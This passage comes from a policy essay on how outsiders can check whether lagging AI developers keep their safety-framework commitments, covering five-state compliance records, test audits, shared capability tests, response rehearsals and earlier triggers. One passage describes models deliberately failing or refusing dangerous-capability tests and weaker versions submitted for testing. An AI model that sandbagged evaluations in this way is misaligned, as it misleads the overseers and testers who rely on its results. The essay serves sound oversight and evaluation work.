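The association later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, the research played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He also concluded that successful programmes usually have outside pressure behind them and often use third parties to check compliance. The nuclear industry's association had both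 outside pressure and third-party checks. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Comparing conduct with and without the promise

All of these studies depend on the same comparison:

effect of a promise = conduct with the promise − conduct expected without it

A duty to hold back a dangerous model has zero effect while a developer has no such model, because the two terms on the right are equal. A standing duty, such as publishing a framework, can already have a positive effect during that time.

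This changes how to read some of the figures on AI companies. METR counted twelve signatories with frameworks, but three of them had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promise can explain at most nine. The average score of 53% on the White House commitments covers only companies that had signed, so it doesn't show how much they would have done without signing.

The methods are harder to apply to AI developers. An IMF member could impose restrictions in any year, and a chemical plant runs every day, so researchers had thousands of occasions on which to compare conduct. For a developer below the thresholds, only standing duties provide such occasions.

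There are also too few companies to detect anything but a large effect. Simmons and Hopkins had about 44 matched pairs, and their interval extended nearly 20 points on either side of the estimate. If each of the ten lagging Seoul signatories had an equally good match, the interval would extend about 41 points each way (the unrounded margin multiplied by √(44/10)). Signing would have to change the share of companies taking a given action by more than 40 points to be distinguishable from chance. The Seoul text is also only about two and a half years old, while the IMF data cover 31 years.

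Few companies that signed at Seoul have a close match among those that didn't. Most leading Western developers signed, and the best-known companies that didn't are Chinese. Z.ai signed and Alibaba did not, yet the Future of Life Institute gave both a D-minus for their safety frameworks. The equal grades are weak evidence that signing made no difference, because Alibaba had signed the Chinese industry pledge and so doesn't show what a company does without a promise. It may also have copied practices from companies that signed at Seoul, just as non-members may have responded to Responsible Care.

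The greatest difference between these cases and AI commitments is what researchers can measure. They can determine whether a country restricts payments and the weight of a factory's emissions. Safety work at an AI company has no agreed unit, and even careful reviewers can disagree about what a framework requires, as METR and the Future of Life Institute did over xAI's. King and Lenox could confirm that their findings held under a different set of toxicity weights because the law required members and non-members alike to report their emissions of each chemical in pounds. For AI developers, the available scores depend mostly on what each company chooses to disclose.

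## Ways to assess adherence when thresholds have not been reached

If outsiders wait for a lagging developer to reach a threshold before judging whether it keeps its commitments, the first real evidence may be a dangerous release. Six methods could produce evidence earlier. The staff time given for each is a rough estimate.

### A record with five states

A bare list of breaches doesn't distinguish a promise that a company kept under pressure from one that never applied. A better record puts each duty in one of five states:

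| State | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Not tested | The company confirms that it ran no relevant test |
| Tested and not triggered | A relevant test put the model below the threshold |
| Triggered and kept | The duty applied and the company did what it had promised |
| Triggered and broken | The duty applied and the company did not do what it had promised |
| Unknown | The published evidence doesn't settle which of the other states is right |

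A standing duty counts as triggered each time it falls due, for example at every release.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological tests for Mistral Large 3, so its entry would be "unknown". The entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro would be "tested and not triggered". Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify because Anthropic added safeguards before determining whether the model had passed the threshold. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company can't show that a fully tested model is far enough below a threshold, it must act as though the model has passed it. The duty therefore applied, and "triggered and kept" is the right entry, with a note that Anthropic acted as a precaution.

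The record should also give breaches as a fraction of the times the duty applied, because one breach in two trigger events is worse than two in twenty. If there were no trigger events, the entry should be "none" rather than a breach rate of zero.

Any researcher willing to read the frameworks and the documents published with each model could keep such a record. Stelling and colleagues made 780 judgements to score twelve frameworks, while tracking six duties for each of the twenty Seoul signatories would take 120 judgements. For a lagging developer, the best entry is usually "tested and not triggered", with the date, the tester and the margin below the threshold. An entry that stays "unknown" through several releases is a bad sign.

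A company could make its record look better by running a weak test or by deleting an inconvenient commitment from its framework. To make this harder, the record should show whether an outsider confirmed each result, and it should keep deleted commitments, with the date each was deleted.

### One company scored twice

Alder, an invented lagging developer, has released four models since it published its framework.

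| Duty | What happened | Simple count | Five-state record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by the promised date | Alder published on time | No breach | Triggered and kept (1 of 1) |
| Publish a risk assessment with each release | Alder did so for three of its four models | Breach | Triggered and broken (1 breach in 4) |
| Add safeguards before releasing a model at the biological threshold | Alder confirms that it ran no biological tests | No breach | Not tested |
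| Add safeguards before releasing a model at the cyberattack threshold | Outside testers put all four models far below it | No breach | Tested and not triggered |
| Secure the weights at either of these thresholds | Only the cyberattack tests took place | No breach | Not tested |
| Pause training at the threshold for automating AI research | Alder has published nothing | No breach | Unknown |

The simple count gives Alder a clean record on five of its six duties, or 83%. The five-state record shows that its duties applied on only five occasions, all under standing duties, and that it failed on one. Alder has shown that its models are far below the cyberattack threshold, but nobody knows how close they are to the biological one. There is no evidence of what Alder would do if it reached either.

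The simple count of breaches also produces misleading rankings. Suppose Birch, an invented leading developer, has two breaches in 30 occasions, ten of which were trigger events. Alder has only one breach, but in five occasions, so its rate is 20% against Birch's 7%. Alder's rate rests on a single missing document, so the comparison doesn't prove that Birch is more reliable, but it removes any reason to rank Alder higher. The record should list trigger events separately from standing duties, because Birch's ten trigger events are much stronger evidence than its other twenty occasions.

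Alder could improve two of its entries by testing its models' biological capabilities. If every model tested far below the threshold, both "not tested" entries would become "tested and not triggered". But if one reached the threshold, Alder would have a breach on its record, because it has already released that model without safeguards. A company that suspects it would fail in this way has a reason not to test. The record should therefore mark breaches that a company found, reported and fixed itself, and these should count less against the company than breaches that outsiders discovered.

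### Auditing the test

An entry of "tested and not triggered" is weak evidence of adherence if the test was poor. An auditor would record when the company trained, tested and released the model, which version it tested, which prompts and tools the testers used, and who employed the testers. The auditor would also ask the company to explain any tests it skipped. Those explanations matter most for developers behind the frontier, because their frameworks often exempt weak models from testing.

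Anthropic's review of its own first year under its policy gives an idea of what an audit might find. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
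- In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing elicitation could hide a dangerous capability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. In ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 65% (1 − 0.9^10), and an attacker who can recognise a working answer needs only one. An audit that checked only the deadlines would have found the delay but not the missing elicitation.

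The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which outside auditors check or repeat the developer's own tests, from robustness assessments, in which they examine the same safety claims with different methods. Repeating a test can expose careless work or selective reporting, but finding something the developer never thought of may take a different method. A lagging developer may have run so few tests that there is little to confirm, so a robustness assessment would usually reveal more.

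In a report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as complementing a company's own safety work, not replacing it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes more ambitious audits. Auditors would have "deep, secure access to non-public information" and would examine a company's information security, safety decisions and internally used models, as well as the products it sells.

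Access to unpublished material can change the verdict. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and it gave METR unpublished material to check the argument. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. An audit can find a company's argument inadequate without showing that the model is dangerous. The result is good for the company if the auditor reproduces the main findings and accepts the reasons for every skipped test.

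An auditor's independence also matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. They also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. But the policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that could automate AI research and is also too heavily redacted for the public to judge. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, can also ask for a review. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. A lagging developer that copied the main rule would owe no outside review for years, because the rule applies only once a model reaches a capability threshold.

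Checking dates and methods might take an auditor two weeks per company, and repeating the tests would take longer. A company could still choose a friendly auditor, narrow the questions or tidy its files beforehand. Someone other than the company should choose the auditor, and the auditor should pick at random which tests to repeat. Both versions of Anthropic's policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously, and an auditor could use those reports to decide what to examine.

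### Measuring every company with the same test

Auditors who examine each company's own tests still can't compare the companies with one another. A comparison would require outsiders to give every company's best model the same tasks, with the same tools and budget, and publish how far each model got. British and American government testers already do much of this for cyberattack capabilities, but mainly with the strongest open models. The same tests could include models from Mistral, Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft.

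A shared test measures capability, but slack also depends on the company's threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, set the companies' cyberattack thresholds side by side:

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of valuable flaws |
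| Microsoft, "High" | An attacker of low to medium skill | Highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled attacker | Finding valuable new flaws and automating their use |
| Magic | A malicious expert, in one of its examples | Finding new flaws, or breaking critical infrastructure, at a tenth of the cost or less |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | No threshold as of January 2026 | No threshold as of January 2026 |

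For most of these companies, experts would have to judge which test score corresponds to the threshold. Magic's example is easier to use because it contains a number. Suppose that finding a certain kind of flaw costs an expert team $1 million without AI and $250,000 with the company's model. The model cuts the cost to a quarter, which falls short of the threshold of a tenth. Jackson and colleagues want all thresholds to be quantitative so that observers can tell when a model is approaching one. They also suggest linking test results to estimates of attackers' behaviour in a network of probabilities. This could help relate scores to thresholds, although the estimates would be uncertain too.

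Repeating the test every year would show roughly how fast a company's models are approaching the threshold. Suppose they completed an average of two steps of the 32-step network attack last year and six this year. At four more steps every year, they would need another six and a half years to finish it, but if the number of steps triples every year, they would need only about eighteen months, which is the time a careful company would plan for.

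A good result would also give a lagging developer evidence for its best defence, which is that its model is safe because it can't do the dangerous task. This inability argument is one type of safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Pistillo points out that existing frameworks already rely on it implicitly. A developer with weak models should find it easier to make than a leader would. A bad result would be finding that a model is much closer to a threshold than its general scores suggested, or having a company refuse to take part.

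Running an existing test is cheap. The highest price UK AISI gave was about 85 dollars for a full attempt, so ten attempts with one model from each of the ten lagging Seoul signatories would cost about 8,500 dollars. Staff time would cost much more, and biological tests in which novices do laboratory work would cost more still.

Companies usually train their models to do well on benchmarks, but they would benefit from a low score on tests for dangerous capabilities. They might submit a weaker version of the model, or train it to refuse the tasks or fail them on purpose. Testers can make this harder by keeping the tasks secret, testing the version that customers get, and removing refusals where they have enough access. They should also re-examine any model that does much worse on the dangerous tasks than on similar harmless ones.

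### Rehearsing the response

A company whose models are well below a threshold may still be unable to do what it has promised to do when they reach it. Observers could test this by telling the company, without warning, to assume that its best model had just tested above the biological threshold, and then timing its response.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has two precedents for assessing adherence before a model reaches a threshold. First, Anthropic promised to prepare for three kinds of emergency and run exercises to make sure it was ready. The three were pausing training because a model had reached a threshold, a security incident involving the weights, and the discovery of a serious way around a released model's safeguards. Second, it promised to pay an outsider roughly once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The outsider would not judge whether the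 company's decisions were right.

Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps the annual review almost word for word but drops the promise to run exercises. Neither version shows whether an exercise or a review took place. An outsider would need a reviewer's report or a statement from the company before recording either duty as "triggered and kept".

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that outside reviews can make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and reassure people inside and outside the companies. A rehearsal could reveal that a company's engineers are unable to carry out its procedures, even if a review found those procedures excellent.

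Version 2.2 also describes measures that could serve as realistic test tasks. If Anthropic couldn't apply its full safeguards immediately, its temporary options included blocking certain answers, using a less capable model for one subject, making its monitoring more sensitive, and moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. Observers could ask a lagging developer to carry out some of these measures by a deadline the developer had set in advance, then try to get dangerous answers out of the model.

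Testers should try every route to the model, because safeguards may be missing on some of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that biological safeguards were not running on chats by the company's contractors. It also describes an access path through which Mythos Preview ran for about two weeks without filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained that problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, so nearly all the delay came before the company noticed. In a good rehearsal, testers would therefore plant a fault and measure how long the company takes to find it. Until somebody checks the safeguards themselves, a commitment classed as "triggered and kept" may only be one that the company believes it kept.

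A lagging developer passes if it meets its own deadlines and the observers can't get past the safeguards. It fails if nobody has the authority to withdraw a product, or if the filters would take months to build. Anthropic expected its stricter security standard to require 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. At that rate, a company with 200 employees would need 10 to 20 people in these roles, and it couldn't hire them in a week.

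A discussion around a table would take senior staff a day. A live rehearsal might take engineers a week or more and could briefly interrupt service for customers. The emergency drill Z.ai reported may have been similar. A developer that publishes its weights can rehearse only the decision to withhold them.

Observers should choose the date and scenario of a rehearsal, because a company could prepare for a date it knew in advance or choose an easy scenario. Even an honest pass has limited value, since it shows that the company could respond but not that it would if responding meant giving up a profitable release. A failure is much stronger evidence, because a company that can't add the safeguards will break its promise whatever its intentions.

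### Duties that start earlier

Companies could also create trigger events sooner by attaching duties to lower levels of capability. Pistillo proposes using "precursory capabilities", which are skills a model must have before it can have the dangerous capability. Because each skill depends on earlier ones, they form a sequence leading to the dangerous capability, and a company could commit to action at several points in it.

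The 32-step network attack lends itself to this. The steps and duties below are invented:

| Average number of steps completed | Duty |
|---|---|
| 8 | Run full cyberattack tests on every new model |
| 16 | Build the safeguards and rehearse using them |
| 24 | Have outsiders try to get past the safeguards |
| 32 | Release no model without them |

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. If Moonshot had made these promises, it would already have kept or broken the first two, whereas a framework with a single threshold at step 32 would have required nothing of it.

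Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a checkpoint before the full threshold for automating research. A model reached the checkpoint when it could carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic aimed to have stricter security in place or nearly in place. It would also publish an update and begin testing for the full threshold. In version 3.4, Anthropic says only that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research "may be sensible".

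Pistillo would like standards bodies to agree on one list of precursory capabilities for all companies. He acknowledges that an international standard usually takes about three years, that experts may disagree about what belongs on the list, and that it would need frequent updates. He therefore suggests starting with whatever experts already agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, and leaving the formal standard until later. That seems right, because many followers are less than three years behind the leaders and could pass a threshold before the standard appeared. A company can also set its own early trigger, as Magic did with its programming score.

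The duties need to require real work. A company that promised only to "review the situation" at step 8 would easily build a record of kept promises. It might also list a skill that a model doesn't need in order to be dangerous, so a dangerous model could trigger nothing. And if the early triggers are too low, harmless models will set them off so often that staff stop taking them seriously. Even well-chosen early duties are usually easier to keep than a promise to hold back a finished model, so keeping them is weaker evidence of what a company would do at the main threshold.

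### Conduct under standing duties

The easiest evidence to obtain is the existing ratings of how well companies publish frameworks, report tests and assign responsibility. Researchers and campaign groups can collect this evidence from public documents. The ratings indicate whether anybody at a company keeps track of its promises.

But this evidence only weakly predicts what a company would do if keeping a promise hurt its business. Publishing a framework is easy compared with holding back a finished model, which can lose a company its customers and its next round of investment. Different people also usually make the two decisions. A policy team may write the framework, but the chief executive and investors will have a say in whether to delay a release. Too few AI companies have faced a commitment that hurt their business to measure how closely keeping easy commitments is related to keeping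 hard ones. Downs and colleagues warned against using compliance with shallow treaties, which require little change in behavior, to predict compliance with deep ones.

Some standing duties are better predictors than others of whether a company will keep its commitments once it reaches a threshold. If a company postpones a launch because it hasn't finished testing, or hires security staff before it has to, it gives up something it wants. Raters should give such conduct more weight than the existence of a written policy, because otherwise a company can get a good score just by writing the policy well.

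### Burden, secrecy and paperwork

A start-up with twenty employees can't spend a month on each of these methods. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden" and lets a developer write one analysis for a broad group of similar models. Small companies could start with the five-state record and a shared test that a government institute runs and pays for. Only those whose models came close to a threshold would need an audit and a live rehearsal. Exempting small companies from the shared test would be a mistake, because without it nobody would know which of them can safely skip the audit and rehearsal.

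Publishing detailed test results can help attackers. If a company published the questions on which its model gave useful advice about a pathogen, for example, it would show attackers what to ask. Anthropic treats its list of worrying weapons capabilities as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Under version 3.4, the company discloses every redaction in its public risk reports and tries to give a brief reason for it. The outside reviewer sees almost everything and comments on whether the redactions are fair. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report. A lagging developer could adopt a simple version of this by publishing the date, the tester and the approximate margin below the threshold, and giving the questions only to the tester. The published details would not help an attacker, so the need for secrecy does not justify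 leaving an entry at "unknown".

The objection about paperwork is harder to answer. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may work better for a company's own planning than for holding it to account. A scorecard built on them can favor companies that write well and penalize those that report their own shortfalls. Anthropic reported four shortfalls in its first year, so a simple breach count would rank it below a company that had never checked. The five-state record reduces this problem by marking that company "unknown" instead of giving it a clean score. Shared tests and live rehearsals reduce it further, because a well-written document won't help a company do well in either.

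### Which methods to use first

Ranked by what they reveal for their cost, the methods come out in this order for a company that is still well below the thresholds:

1. **The five-state record.** It costs a few days' work per company and immediately separates measured slack from silence. It also shows which of the other methods a particular company needs.
2. **A shared test.** It replaces guesses about slack with a measurement. Most of the cost lies in building it, and all the companies share that cost.
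3. **Rehearsals.** No other method shows whether a company is able to carry out its promise. They rank below the shared test because they disrupt the company's work and because a pass says little about its willingness.
4. **Test audits.** If outsiders have already measured the distance to a threshold, checking the company's own tests adds less. Audits should move up to second place once a model comes near a threshold, since the company's own results will then decide whether it has to act.
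5. **Earlier triggers.** They are the only method that creates new trigger events, and in the long run they could be worth more than anything else on the list. They rank low because a common list would take years to agree on, and because a company choosing its own triggers can choose easy ones.
6. **Conduct under standing duties.** It costs almost nothing to collect, but existing ratings already contain most of what there is to learn from it, and it says least about how a company would behave when keeping its word was expensive.
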